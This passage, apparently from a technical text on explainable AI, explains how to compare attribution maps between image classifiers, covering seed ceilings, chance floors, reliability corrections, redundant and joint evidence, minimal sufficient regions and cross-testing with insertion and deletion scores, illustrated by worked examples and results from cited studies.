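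In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) measured agreement within and across architectures. Their models predicted how authentic people would find an AI-generated image, on a scale from 0 to 100. They used 1,367 images and six pretrained networks: VGG16, VGG19, ResNet152, DenseNet161, EfficientNetB3 and a ResNet trained without labels using Barlow Twins. They kept each pretrained network fixed and trained only a small network on top of it, ten times per architecture.

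For each image, the ten maps of one architecture were compared in pairs, by their correlation and by the intersection over union of their top 5% of pixels. For two unrelated maps, the intersection over union would be about 0.03.

| Architecture | Grad-CAM, correlation | Grad-CAM, top 5% | LIME, correlation | LIME, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| ResNet152 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
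| DenseNet161 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| VGG16 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.44 |

The ceiling on agreement between maps depends on the architecture, the attribution method and the similarity measure. It has to be measured, because similar predictions don't guarantee similar maps. Predictions from different variants of EfficientNetB3 correlated at 0.85 and those from variants of VGG16 at 0.84, but the top 5% of their Grad-CAM maps had an intersection over union of 0.46 for EfficientNetB3 and 0.81 for VGG16.

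Agreement across architectures was much lower. For Grad-CAM, Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the ten maps of each architecture and then correlated the averages. The correlations among the four architectures other than VGG tended to be positive, but were well below those within each architecture. For LIME, most correlations were low.

They also used multi-scale pixel masking, a form of occlusion that sets squares of 3, 17 and 65 pixels around every pixel to zero and averages the drops in the predicted rating. The mean correlation between the maps of different architectures was near zero for every pair except VGG16 and VGG19, where it was 0.35. On some images, though, maps of different architectures correlated above 0.5.

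The near-zero correlations are hard to interpret because the study did not measure how well masking maps agree between variants of the same architecture. Masking one image took about two hours for all 60 variants, so Re Depaolini and Hasson used only one variant of each architecture for this comparison. If the masking maps of two ResNet152 variants correlated at only 0.1, a near-zero correlation between ResNet152 and DenseNet161 would be unremarkable. Re Depaolini and Hasson suggest that the fine detail and weak smoothing of the masking maps may have limited the correlations.

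Their Grad-CAM and LIME ceilings show how stable the small added network is, because all ten variants of an architecture share the same pretrained network. Grad-CAM uses identical feature maps in all ten, which makes a correlation of 0.99 less surprising. Retraining the whole network could give a much lower value. The variants also differ in how the images were split into training and test sets, as well as in their seeds, and the different splits may lower the ceilings. Predicting a rating is also a different task from choosing a class, and the features that make an image look authentic may be spread more widely than those that identify a dog.

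Explanations from different types of model also show low agreement on tabular data. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the SHAP values of models with identical predictions on 24 data sets. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons, and it was higher between two models of the same type than between, for example, a tree-based model and a linear one. A linear model gives each feature a fixed weight, so its SHAP value for one feature can't depend on the value of another, while a tree-based model's can. Two image networks usually differ less than a tree-based and a linear model do, but the result is a reason to expect agreement between A and B to fall below the ceiling whenever their designs differ, even if they agree on every label.

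### Maps with no reason to match

The simplest baseline for agreement is the similarity between classifier A's map of one image and classifier B's map of a different image. It requires no further runs of the classifiers, because the maps already exist. The researcher shuffles B's maps so that none is paired with A's map of the same image, computes the usual similarity scores, and repeats this perhaps 100 times. Any remaining agreement comes from features common to most maps, such as a bright center or the smoothness produced by large occlusion windows.

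Shuffling maps only among images of the same class gives a stricter baseline. Two portraits of Pomeranians may both have the face in the upper middle, so A's map of one can resemble B's map of the other. If A's and B's maps are no more similar for the same portrait than for two different ones, their similarity may come from the usual position of the face.

Another useful reference is a smooth, round blob in the middle of the image. The researcher chooses the width that best fits A's maps on a separate set of images, then correlates the blob with A's maps on the test images. If the blob correlates with A's maps at 0.45 and B's maps correlate with them at 0.40, then a blob that is the same for every image predicts A's maps better than B's maps do.

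The blob and the shuffled images can't detect agreement caused by the image itself. If both models react to the contrast between the fill and its surroundings, their maps of the same photograph will match for reasons that have little to do with the object, and the match will disappear when the images differ. To measure this agreement, the researcher makes maps from an untrained network with B's architecture and random weights, using the same occluded images and settings, and compares them with A's maps. The score for A and B has to exceed the highest of the three floors.

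For top-k overlap, some studies build the chance level into the score. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, compared explanations from 100 decision-tree models and from 32 graph neural networks, all of which predicted a driver's actions. They used Fleiss' kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement is the share of cells that two maps both mark as important or both mark as unimportant, and kappa corrects it for chance. If each map has k important cells out of n, and the chance level is based on those proportions, kappa reduces to (overlap − k/n) / (1 − k/n), where overlap is the share of one map's important cells that are also important in the other. An overlap of 0.40 in the top 10% gives (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.33. The chance level has to match the threshold. Two unrelated maps agree on 82% of their cells at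 this threshold, because most cells are unimportant in both, so assuming 50% agreement by chance would give them a kappa of 0.64 instead of 0.

Even the correct chance level is calculated on the assumption that the important cells could be anywhere in the image. This is rarely true of photographs, so kappa does not replace the other floors.

### Scrambling the weights

The attribution method itself can also make maps agree. Adebayo and colleagues designed their 2018 weight-randomisation test, described in the previous section, to detect this. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. If a method's maps depend on what a network has learned, they should change in both tests.

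Some methods failed these tests. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised the model's upper layers, Guided Backpropagation still outlined the main object, much as an edge detector would. A researcher who used such a method to compare A and B would get two similar outlines of the same dog, and a high similarity score, whatever the two models had learned. Re Depaolini and Hasson chose Grad-CAM partly because it had passed the tests.

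Occlusion has some built-in protection against producing maps that don't depend on the model's weights, because each value is the difference between two of the model's outputs. Scrambling the last layer changes how the class score responds to every hidden window, so the map should change too. But a network with random weights still responds to changes in pixel values, and its score will often change more when a window alters the picture strongly than when the window blends in. The sizes of the values on that network's map may therefore follow the contrast between the fill and the photograph.

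The direction of this response is arbitrary in an untrained network. Over several random networks, the signed correlations with A's map should average about zero, although individual correlations can be strongly positive or negative. Taking absolute values may turn the negative correlations positive and can raise the average well above zero. This is another reason to keep the signs, and a reason to use perhaps ten random networks for the floor and report the spread of their scores.

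A method that passes with one network and fill need not pass with another, so it makes sense to repeat the test in each comparison. For occlusion, this takes little work:

1. Make A's maps of about 50 images in the usual way.
2. Replace the weights of A's last layer with random values, leave the rest unchanged, and make the maps again.
3. Repeat with more layers randomised, until the whole network is random.
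4. Correlate each new set of maps with the original set.

If the correlation stays high, the maps contain a pattern that does not depend on what A has learned. Changing the fill or the class score may remove this pattern. The largest value on each new map also needs checking, because an untrained network may give every class almost the same probability no matter which part of the image is hidden, and the map will then be nearly flat.

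### Correcting for unreliable maps

Suppose the maps from two copies of A correlate at 0.64, the maps from two copies of B correlate at 0.81, and the maps from A and B correlate at 0.40. Some of the difference between A and B comes from chance in training, and a standard correction estimates how much.

It treats each copy's map as the sum of a pattern common to all copies of the model and a random part specific to that copy. The correlation between two copies, r_AA, is then the share of the variance that comes from the common pattern. In the theory of psychological tests, where the same problem arises with test scores, this share is called the reliability. A single map correlates with its model's common pattern at √r_AA. If the random parts of A and B are unrelated, they lower the correlation between the two models by a factor of √(r_AA × r_BB), and dividing by this factor undoes the effect:

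corrected r = r_AB / √(r_AA × r_BB) = 0.40 / √(0.64 × 0.81) = 0.40 / 0.72 = 0.56

Even if the common patterns of A and B were identical, the highest correlation to expect between single copies of them would be 0.72. Re Depaolini and Hasson calculated the same kind of limit for the correlation between human ratings and the predictions of their Barlow Twins model. The ratings had a reliability of 0.67 and the predictions 0.91, so the limit was √(0.67 × 0.91) = 0.78. The observed correlation was 0.62.

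Averaging the maps of several copies makes them more reliable. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of m maps as

m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

DenseNet161's Grad-CAM maps correlated at 0.78, so the average of ten maps has a reliability of 7.8 / 8.02 = 0.97. Chance differences between variants can therefore explain very little of the low Grad-CAM agreement across architectures in that study. The masking maps came from only one variant per architecture, so averaging did not reduce the effect of chance differences on their agreement.

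The correction amplifies errors when the reliabilities are low. With both at 0.20, a correlation of 0.15 becomes 0.75 and a correlation of 0.20 becomes 1.00, and the corrected value can exceed 1. The correction also overestimates agreement if the random parts of A and B are related, for example because both models started from the same pretrained weights. It applies to Pearson correlations but not to top-k overlap, so for overlap it is better to report the ceiling and floor beside the score.

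The correction also counts the bright middle as part of each model's common pattern, so 0.56 may still include agreement that would remain if the images were shuffled. Subtracting each model's average map over all images before computing the three correlations removes the layout shared by all images.

A more serious problem with the correction is that differences between seeds are not always noise. They are noise when the question is about two designs, such as whether ResNets and vision transformers tend to depend on the same regions, but not when it is about two particular networks. Watson and colleagues recall pneumonia classifiers that had learned to detect a metal token placed by radiologists, which revealed the hospital where the X-ray was taken. Suppose two of five copies of model A depend on such a token and three depend on the lungs. The correction would treat this difference as noise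 and raise the estimated agreement with B. But a hospital that uses one of the two faulty copies has a real problem, and the relevant figure is the uncorrected correlation between its own network and B.

In this example, the average map of the five copies may describe none of them, because it shows some dependence on the token and some on the lungs. A histogram of the correlations between copies would show two groups, and the researcher could compare B with each group separately.

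Even the maps of two particular networks contain some measurement noise, which the researcher can estimate without retraining. Shifting the grid of windows by a few pixels, or drawing new values for a random fill, gives a second map of the same network. If these repeat maps correlate with the originals at 0.95 for A and 0.90 for B, an observed correlation of 0.40 between A and B becomes 0.40 / √(0.95 × 0.90) = 0.43 after correction. A company that bought its classifiers and can't retrain them has to rely on such repeats. It should not present the repeat correlations as a seed ceiling, which would probably be lower.

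### Images and seeds as samples

The final figures depend partly on chance, both in which images the researcher tested and in which copies of each model came out of training.

The bootstrap in the previous section gives the uncertainty in one median due to the choice of images. To find out whether A and B really fall below the ceiling, the researcher should compute the median for A and B and the median for the retrained copies on the same random draw of images, record the difference, and repeat this for a thousand draws. The middle 95% of the differences is an approximate confidence interval. This is more precise than comparing two separate intervals, because an image that is difficult for every network lowers both medians at once.

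The images may not be independent. Ten X-rays of one patient, or ten frames of one video, resemble one another much more than ten random images do. In that case, each draw has to take whole patients or whole videos.

Training several copies of each model from different seeds shows how much the result depends on the particular copies. With five copies of A and five of B, there are 25 pairs across the models and 10 within each. The 25 cross-model pairs come from only ten networks, so they are not independent measurements. One unusual copy of A affects five of them, as well as four of the ten pairs within A. The bootstrap can allow for this by resampling copies as well as images, and leaving out any pair that matches a copy with itself.

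To test how many networks they needed, Apicella and colleagues drew smaller samples from their pools and used them to estimate the share of networks close to the best accuracy. The typical standard deviation of this estimate fell from 0.097 with 10 networks to 0.046 with 50 and 0.032 with 100. Measuring map similarity may take fewer networks, but a ceiling based on two copies is a single number with no estimate of its error. Making the maps rarely limits the number of copies, because it usually takes far less computing time than training them. In the worked example with 729 windows and 500 images, ten networks need about 3.6 million passes, or roughly an hour at 1,000 images a second.

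The ceiling also varies from image to image. In the study by Re Depaolini and Hasson, images that people rated as more authentic had more consistent Grad-CAM maps for two of the six architectures. It is therefore worth computing the ceiling for each image and reporting it beside the score for A and B. If copies of A correlate with one another at only 0.3 on an image, a correlation of 0.1 between A and B is little evidence of a difference. If copies of A correlate with one another at 0.9, and so do copies of B, a correlation of 0.1 between A and B suggests a consistent difference between the two designs, which makes that image a good one to examine first.

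## When evidence is redundant or combined

An occlusion map shows how a classifier's output changes when one window of the image is hidden and the rest stays visible. If the classifier can use another part in place of the hidden one, or needs several parts together, the map is misleading as a list of the parts it uses, even though every value on the map may be correct.

### Either part is enough

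Suppose model B can recognise a dog by its head or by its tail. It gives "dog" a probability of 0.95 on the whole image, 0.94 without the head, 0.94 without the tail and 0.05 without both. Hiding either part alone lowers the probability by only 0.01, so B's map is almost blank, even though hiding both lowers it by 0.90.

Model A uses only the head. Its probability is 0.95 when the head is in view and 0.05 when it is not, so its map peaks at 0.90 over the head and is zero over the tail. The two maps differ even though both models use the head.

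The map stays nearly blank in log-odds too, because B's log-odds fall by only 0.19 without the head, compared with 5.9 without both parts. Dividing the map by its highest value makes the head and tail bright, but a patch of grass that changed the probability by 0.005 because B reacted to the fill would look half as important as the head. A larger window helps only if the two parts are close together. On a dog in profile, a window that covers both head and tail covers most of the dog.

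*Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tests attribution methods on this problem with images in which either of two patches is enough for the full prediction. A good method should mark both patches. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small region that preserves the output, usually marked only one. Most other methods marked both, but some of these also marked a patch that had no influence, so they may have marked the two patches for reasons unrelated to their effect on the prediction. Ordinary occlusion would mark neither patch, because hiding one leaves the other in place.

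### Both parts are needed

The opposite error occurs with model C, which needs the head and the tail together. Model D adds up the evidence from the two parts.

| Model | Whole image | Without head | Without tail | Without both | Map value, head | Map value, tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, head only | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| B, either part | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
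| C, both parts | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| D, sum of parts | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

On C's map, each part gets a value of 0.90, because hiding either one lowers the model's output as much as hiding both. The values add up to 1.80, twice the drop from hiding both parts. Each value on C's map is also twice the corresponding value on D's, so the Pearson correlation between the maps is 1.

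*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that occlusion gives values only to single features and none to sets of features. Measuring the missing value for a pair takes one more pass, with both parts hidden:

joint effect = fall without both − fall without head − fall without tail

This is 0.90 − 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.88 for B, 0.90 − 0.90 − 0.90 = −0.90 for C, and zero for A and D. A positive value means the parts can replace each other, and a negative value means they work only together.

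A version of this check that takes little computation covers the whole image. The researcher adds up the falls in score over a set of non-overlapping windows, then compares the total with the fall when the fill replaces everything. A total far below that fall suggests redundancy, and a total far above it suggests that the model needs several parts at once. The check is rough because an image made entirely of fill is far off-distribution, and because redundancy in one place can cancel joint dependence in another.

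### Hiding several regions at once

One remedy is to hide every pair of windows, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of windows. A 7 × 7 grid has 1,176 pairs, and the 729 windows in the earlier worked example have 265,356. Hiding pairs also fails if a model can use any one of three parts, because one part always remains visible.

RISE avoids listing the combinations by hiding random parts of the image many times. It gives each pixel the average class score of the images in which that pixel was visible. If the head and the tail are each visible half the time, independently of each other, B's average is 0.945 for either part and 0.72 for a patch of grass, so both parts now stand out from the background.

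A part's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the parts could appear. For B, the head adds 0.89 if it appears before the tail and 0.01 if after, which averages to 0.45. The tail's value is also 0.45. A's values are 0.90 for the head and zero for the tail, so the comparison now correctly shows that both models use the head.

But averaging also hides how the classifiers combine the two parts. In C, the head adds nothing if it appears first and 0.90 if it appears second, which again averages to 0.45. In D, it adds 0.45 either way. B, C and D therefore have identical Shapley values, although B needs only one of the parts, C needs both and D adds their contributions. *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions* (2023) keeps some of this information by computing Shapley values for pairs of features and using them to find groups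 of features that can replace one another. Masking features from these groups barely changed the models' accuracy.

### Searching for minimal sufficient regions

A search for minimal sufficient regions starts from the other end. It asks how little of the image the model needs to keep its prediction. In the version by Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, a set of patches N is a minimal sufficient region of image x if

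s(N) ≥ 0.9 × s(x), and s(n) < 0.9 × s(x) for every smaller set n inside N

Here s is the probability of the target class, and s(N) is that probability when every patch outside N is replaced with fill. In the dog example, the threshold is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Partial explanations are smaller sets of patches inside these regions, and at the 50% level they only have to reach 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475.

| Model | Shapley values, head and tail | Minimal sufficient regions | Partial explanations at 50% |
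|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 and 0.00 | Head | None |
| B | 0.45 and 0.45 | Head; tail | None |
| C | 0.45 and 0.45 | Head with tail | None |
| D | 0.45 and 0.45 | Head with tail | Head; tail |

The regions separate A, B and C from one another, and the partial explanations separate C from D.

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) distinguishes sufficient sets of pixels from necessary ones. Hiding a window tests whether that window is necessary. B's map is blank because B has no single necessary part, while C has two necessary parts, neither of which is sufficient. The paper proves that every sufficient set overlaps every necessary one if the classifier is monotonic, meaning that revealing more of the image never undoes the label. Real networks can violate this condition. In a photograph of a harvester, Jiang and colleagues found a few patches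 that gave the correct class 135% of its probability on the full image, so the rest of the picture must have lowered that probability.

Testing every combination of 49 patches would take 2⁴⁹ passes, about 560 trillion. Shitole and colleagues use a beam search instead, which follows only the most promising combinations. With a beam of five, the width that Jiang and colleagues chose, it works like this:

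1. Divide the image into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and rank them with an attribution map.
2. Take the five highest-ranked patches as five separate regions.
3. Extend each region by one patch in 15 ways, using the 15 highest-ranked patches that it does not yet contain. This makes up to 75 candidates.
4. Show the model each candidate with the rest of the image blurred, and record the probability of the target class.
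5. Keep the five best candidates and return to step 3, until the regions reach 90% of the original probability.
6. Accept a region only if no smaller set inside it also reaches 90%.

The attribution map from the first step limits what the search can find. The search may never include a low-ranked patch in any region, so an occlusion map that leaves B's tail blank would guide it poorly. The number of regions it finds is best treated as a minimum.

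### How common redundancy is

Shitole and colleagues ran the search on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with a VGG network. Ten patches or fewer, about a fifth of the picture, were enough for 80% of the images. Their figures for the number of separate regions per image contradict each other. They report an average of 1.87 regions that share no patches, and two as the most common number, but also a breakdown in which 79% of the images have only one.

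Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) give better counts in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*. Their method moves a circle over the image and shows the model only the pixels inside it. When the model gives the original label, the method removes any pixels that aren't necessary for that label. Otherwise, it enlarges or moves the circle. They applied the method to about 3,900 ImageNet images and kept only regions that did not overlap.

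On 48% of the images, ResNet50 had two or more regions that each kept the original label and at least 90% of its probability, compared with 13% for ConvNeXt-Large and 5% for the transformer ViT-B/32. When a region only had to keep the label, the figures were 92%, 98% and 31%. By either rule, ResNet50 has spare evidence far more often than ViT-B/32, so hiding one window is more likely to leave ResNet50 with enough evidence to classify the image. An occlusion comparison of these two networks could therefore show a difference caused by redundancy rather than by where the useful evidence lies.

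Redundant evidence can also hide a fault in a classifier. In one photograph, ResNet50 returned the label "tennis racket" for two regions that contain part of the racket (probability about 0.23 each) and for a piece of the player's shorts (0.25). An occlusion map could easily miss the model's use of the shorts, because the racket is still in view when a window covers them. If another model used only the racket, the two maps might match well, and the difference between the models would matter only in a picture of someone in shorts without a racket.

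Some kinds of image don't have this problem. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) used a related tool on medical images and found no image in its data sets with more than one sufficient region. The quick check on the total of the falls is a reasonable way to find out whether a new data set needs the slower search.

### How architectures combine evidence

Jiang and colleagues, whose paper appeared in 2022 and at the CVPR conference in 2024, used these searches to compare 13 networks on 5,000 ImageNet images. These are the averages per image for 11 of them, with a blurred fill:

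| Model | Type | Sufficient regions | Patches per region | Partial explanations at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Older convolutional | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet50 | Older convolutional | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 | ResNet50 with newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional, with transformer features | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
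| Nest-T | Transformer | 7.2 | 8.8 | 6,006 |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| PiT-S | Transformer | 7.9 | 7.5 | 3,862 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | Transformer taught by a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |
| PiT-S, distilled | Transformer taught by a convolutional network | 10.1 | 5.9 | 334 |
| LeViT-256 | Transformer taught by a convolutional network | 12.6 | 5.5 | 254 |

Jiang and colleagues call a network disjunctive if it can use any of several small sets of patches, like model B. They call it compositional if its confidence comes from many patches and drops only a little when one is removed, like model D. They interpret most convolutional networks and the distilled transformers as more disjunctive, and the other transformers as more compositional. ConvNeXt-T shows both kinds of behaviour.

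The differences in the last column arise partly because networks with larger regions have more sets to count. A region of six patches contains 62 smaller sets, and a region of eight contains 254. If all 8.9 of Swin-T's regions had a typical eight patches, they would contain at most about 2,260 smaller sets, far fewer than the 7,268 reported. Unless the count includes the same set more than once, much of the average must come from images with very large regions, since a single region of 14 patches contains 16,382 smaller sets. The median, or the share of smaller sets that pass the threshold, would describe a typical image better.

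Jiang and colleagues warn that these are trends over a whole data set. On many images all the networks have few regions of similar size, and any network can behave either way on a particular image. The gaps can also be large, as on photographs of a water tower and a school bus, where the distilled DeiT-S had 50 sufficient regions and other networks had between 3 and 19.

The most convincing evidence comes from changing one part of a network at a time. Jiang and colleagues first reduced the area that each layer of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T combines, which lowered the partial-explanation counts by about 40%. They then replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation in these modified networks. Both keep the numbers inside a network in a suitable range, but layer normalisation rescales all the channels of an image together, while batch normalisation rescales each channel separately.

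This change reduced the count at the 50% level by 78% in both networks, from 3,090 to 673 in ConvNeXt and from 4,276 to 943 in Swin. The number and average size of the sufficient regions changed much less. ConvNeXt had 9.3 regions per image before and after, and their average size went from 6.6 to 6.5 patches. For Swin, Jiang and colleagues report that the number of regions rose from 8.1 to 9.4 and their average size fell from 7.5 to 7.2 patches. Larger regions therefore seem unlikely to account for the difference in partial explanations. Accuracy fell by only half a percentage point in each network.

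They suggest that batch normalisation allows a few very active channels to dominate the prediction, so losing the patch behind one of them greatly weakens it. Their measurements of channel activity fit this explanation. Their tests with several training seeds did not include these modified networks, but the effect is large and appears in two different designs. Architecture alone does not determine the result, though, since distillation from a convolutional network cut DeiT-S's count by 81% and PiT-S's by 91%.

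All these counts used a blurred fill, and those for Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T are far lower with a grey fill. Finding all the partial explanations is also slow. On one graphics processor, it took 30 seconds per image for ResNet50 and 765 seconds for Swin-T, so 5,000 images would take about 1.7 days and 44 days.

### Top label or 90% of the probability

In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) object to the threshold that Jiang and colleagues use, under which a region passes if it keeps 90% of the original probability, even if another class now has a higher one. With a low enough threshold, any set of patches would count as sufficient. The problem is worst for images the model was unsure about. If "grey fox" had a probability of 0.30 on the full image, a region that gives "grey fox" 0.27 and "hyena" 0.40 would pass as sufficient for "grey fox".

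Chockler and colleagues had measured how often this happens in the patch search with ResNet50. At the 90% threshold, the original label still ranked first for 94% of the regions found on ImageNet, and for 84% and 86% on two other data sets. At a 1% threshold, the ImageNet figure was 2%. The objection is therefore right in principle but makes little difference to the sufficient regions of Jiang and colleagues.

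It may matter more for their partial explanations. A class with a probability above 0.5 must rank first, so a region that keeps 90% of the original probability is certain to keep the class first if that probability exceeded 0.56. A region that keeps only 50% never gives this certainty, because half of a probability of 1 is only 0.5. Some of Swin-T's 7,268 partial explanations may therefore be sets of patches that the network would label as something else.

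The rule that Kelly and colleagues prefer has the opposite weakness. It accepts any region that returns the original top label, even if the label's probability is low. With 1,000 classes, the top label can have a probability of only a few per cent. For ConvNeXt-Large, 98% of images had several qualifying regions under this rule, but only 13% did when the regions also had to keep 90% of the probability. A comparison of two models is safest if regions must meet both conditions.

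### Where the regions lie

The number and size of the regions describe how a network combines evidence but not which parts of the image it uses. Kelly and colleagues compared positions as well, in 15 models from five families: Inception, ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and EVA (a large transformer). They used 1,000 ImageNet images and a tool called ReX, which works with pixels instead of a fixed grid. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) describes the tool in full. In outline, it proceeds as follows:

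1. Divide the image into four random parts and set every combination of parts to zero in turn.
2. Record which of the resulting images keep the original label, and give credit to the parts that made this possible.
3. Split those parts into smaller ones and repeat.
4. Start again from a new random division, 20 times in all, and combine the credit into one map.
5. Add pixels to a blank image in order of credit until the original label returns.

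The average region ranged from 5% of the image for a ConvNeXt-V2 Huge to 25% for Inception-ResNet V2. EVA Giant, which has over a billion parameters, needed 5.4%. Regions were larger by about 2.6% of the image when the label was wrong.

Kelly and colleagues call the large models "myopic" and suggest that such small regions may be a sign of overfitting. Tolerance of zero-filled pixels is at least as likely an explanation. The search tests each model on images that are mostly zeros, and a model that handles these badly needs more of the picture to return the right label. Kelly and colleagues say that Inception handles such images less well. Region size therefore depends on both how much evidence a model needs and how well it handles missing pixels.

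To compare positions, they took the best model from each of the five families and used the images that all five models classified correctly. The average Dice coefficient between two models ranged from 0.141 (EVA Giant and Inception V4) to 0.304 (ConvNeXt and ViT Large). They conclude that the models do not rely on the same pixels.

Differences in size make these figures look lower than they should. On correctly classified images, EVA Giant's regions cover 5.2% of the picture on average and Inception V4's cover 22.4%. Even if the small region always lay entirely inside the large one, the Dice coefficient would be only

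2 × 5.2 / (5.2 + 22.4) = 0.38

Two regions of these sizes placed at random would share on average 0.052 × 0.224 = 1.2% of the image, which gives a Dice coefficient of 0.08. The observed coefficient is 0.141, and the highest possible for these sizes is 0.38. About 37% of EVA Giant's region lies inside Inception V4's, compared with 22% expected by chance.

The same calculation can be done for every pair. The last column below places the observed value on a scale from chance (0) to the limit (1). The ConvNeXt and ResNet sizes are those of the most accurate model in each family.

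| Pair | Dice | Chance | Limit | Position between chance and limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt and ViT | 0.304 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| EVA and ViT | 0.253 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| EVA and ConvNeXt | 0.287 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| ResNet and Inception | 0.282 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| EVA and Inception | 0.141 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| ConvNeXt and Inception | 0.163 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| ViT and Inception | 0.225 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
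| EVA and ResNet | 0.165 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| ViT and ResNet | 0.232 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| ConvNeXt and ResNet | 0.162 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.14 |

After allowing for size, ResNet and Inception are as similar as EVA and Inception, although the first pair's raw Dice coefficient is about twice as high. The adjusted scores are between 0.27 and 0.32 for the three pairs among EVA, ConvNeXt and ViT, and between 0.14 and 0.19 for every pair that includes ResNet or Inception. These are estimates based on average sizes, while the real limit differs from image to image, and the chance values ignore the tendency of objects to be near the middle. Even so, no pair comes close to its limit.

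This still does not show that the models need different parts of the image. Kelly and colleagues compared only the region with the most credit for each model, and they acknowledge that an image may contain others. In their photograph of a seashell, ResNet152's region shares no pixels with that of another model, which uses the upper part of the shell, as most of the others do. ResNet152 might also label the shell correctly from the upper part. Likewise, if the search happened to pick the tail for model B, its Dice coefficient with model A would be zero, even though B can recognise the dog from the head.

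Every run also used the same random seed. With a different seed, a second run on the same model might pick a different region, and the overlap between two such runs would be a useful ceiling for the overlap between models.

### Comparing all the regions

For a fairer comparison, the researcher can find as many sufficient regions as possible for both models, A and B. For each of A's regions, the researcher takes the highest Dice coefficient with any of B's regions, then averages these values. Doing the same for each of B's regions gives a second average, which may be quite different.

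In the dog example, A's only region is the head, which B also has, so the score from A to B is 1. The score from B to A is 0.5 because A has a match for B's head region but not for its tail region. Together, the two scores show that B can use everything A can use and also the tail, which a single symmetric score would not show.

The more regions B has, the more likely one of them is to match a given region of A's by chance. The floor should therefore be calculated the same way, by comparing each of A's regions to all of B's regions from a different image. If B has ten regions on one image and two on another, limiting both images to the same number of regions before comparing the scores also helps.

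## Showing one model the regions the other relies on

Two models can rely on different regions of an image even when each could classify it from the other's regions. A more direct test than comparing their maps is to show model B only the regions that matter to model A and measure B's score. Jiang and colleagues call this cross-testing. It needs no formula for the similarity of two maps, and a shift of a few pixels between them matters little as long as B can still recognise what it is shown.

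### Insertion and deletion scores

Cross-testing usually reveals the regions gradually:

1. Rank the cells of A's map from highest to lowest.
2. Start with an image made entirely of fill, such as a heavily blurred copy of the photograph.
3. Reveal the cells in order of rank, a few per cent of the image at a time, and record B's probability for the target class after each step.
4. Average these probabilities over the whole sequence. This is B's insertion score on A's regions.
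5. Swap the models and repeat.

With T steps and probabilities s₀ to s_T, the average is the area under the curve:

insertion score = (s₀/2 + s₁ + s₂ + … + s_(T−1) + s_T/2) / T

The deletion score uses the same formula but starts with the whole image and hides the highest-ranked cells first. If B also relies on A's regions, B's insertion score should be high and its deletion score low.

Suppose B's probability is 0.10 on the fill alone, then 0.50, 0.70, 0.80 and finally 0.90 as each quarter of the image appears. The insertion score is (0.05 + 0.50 + 0.70 + 0.80 + 0.45) / 4 = 0.625. A less confident model might go from 0 to 0.30, 0.45, 0.525 and 0.60 on the same images, which gives 0.394. Jiang and colleagues correct for such differences with

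normalised score = (s − b) / (t − b)

where s is the insertion or deletion score, t is the model's average confidence on full images and b its average on fully blurred ones. Using the two ends of each curve as t and b, the first model gets (0.625 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.66 and the second 0.394 / 0.60 = 0.66, so they gain equally from the same regions. A normalised score can exceed 1, because some networks are more confident on part of an image than on all of it.

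The correction lines up the ends of the two curves but not their shapes. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* warns that insertion and deletion curves from different models are not directly comparable unless the models' outputs are equally calibrated, meaning that their probabilities are equally realistic. Take two two-class models that are identical except that one has logits twice as large. Both give a probability of 0.5 on the fill alone. Their log-odds are 1 and 2 with half of an image revealed, and 4 and 8 with all of it revealed. The normalised values at the halfway point are 0.48 and 0.76, although the models use the same evidence. Recording whether B's top label is correct, instead of its probability, avoids this problem because doubling the logits never changes the top label.

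Researchers often trust insertion more than deletion. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) treats insertion as the main measure because deletion can produce off-distribution images. But the first steps of insertion use images that are nearly all fill, which are at least as unusual. Reporting both scores makes sense, especially since they can lead to different conclusions.

### Nineteen networks on one another's regions

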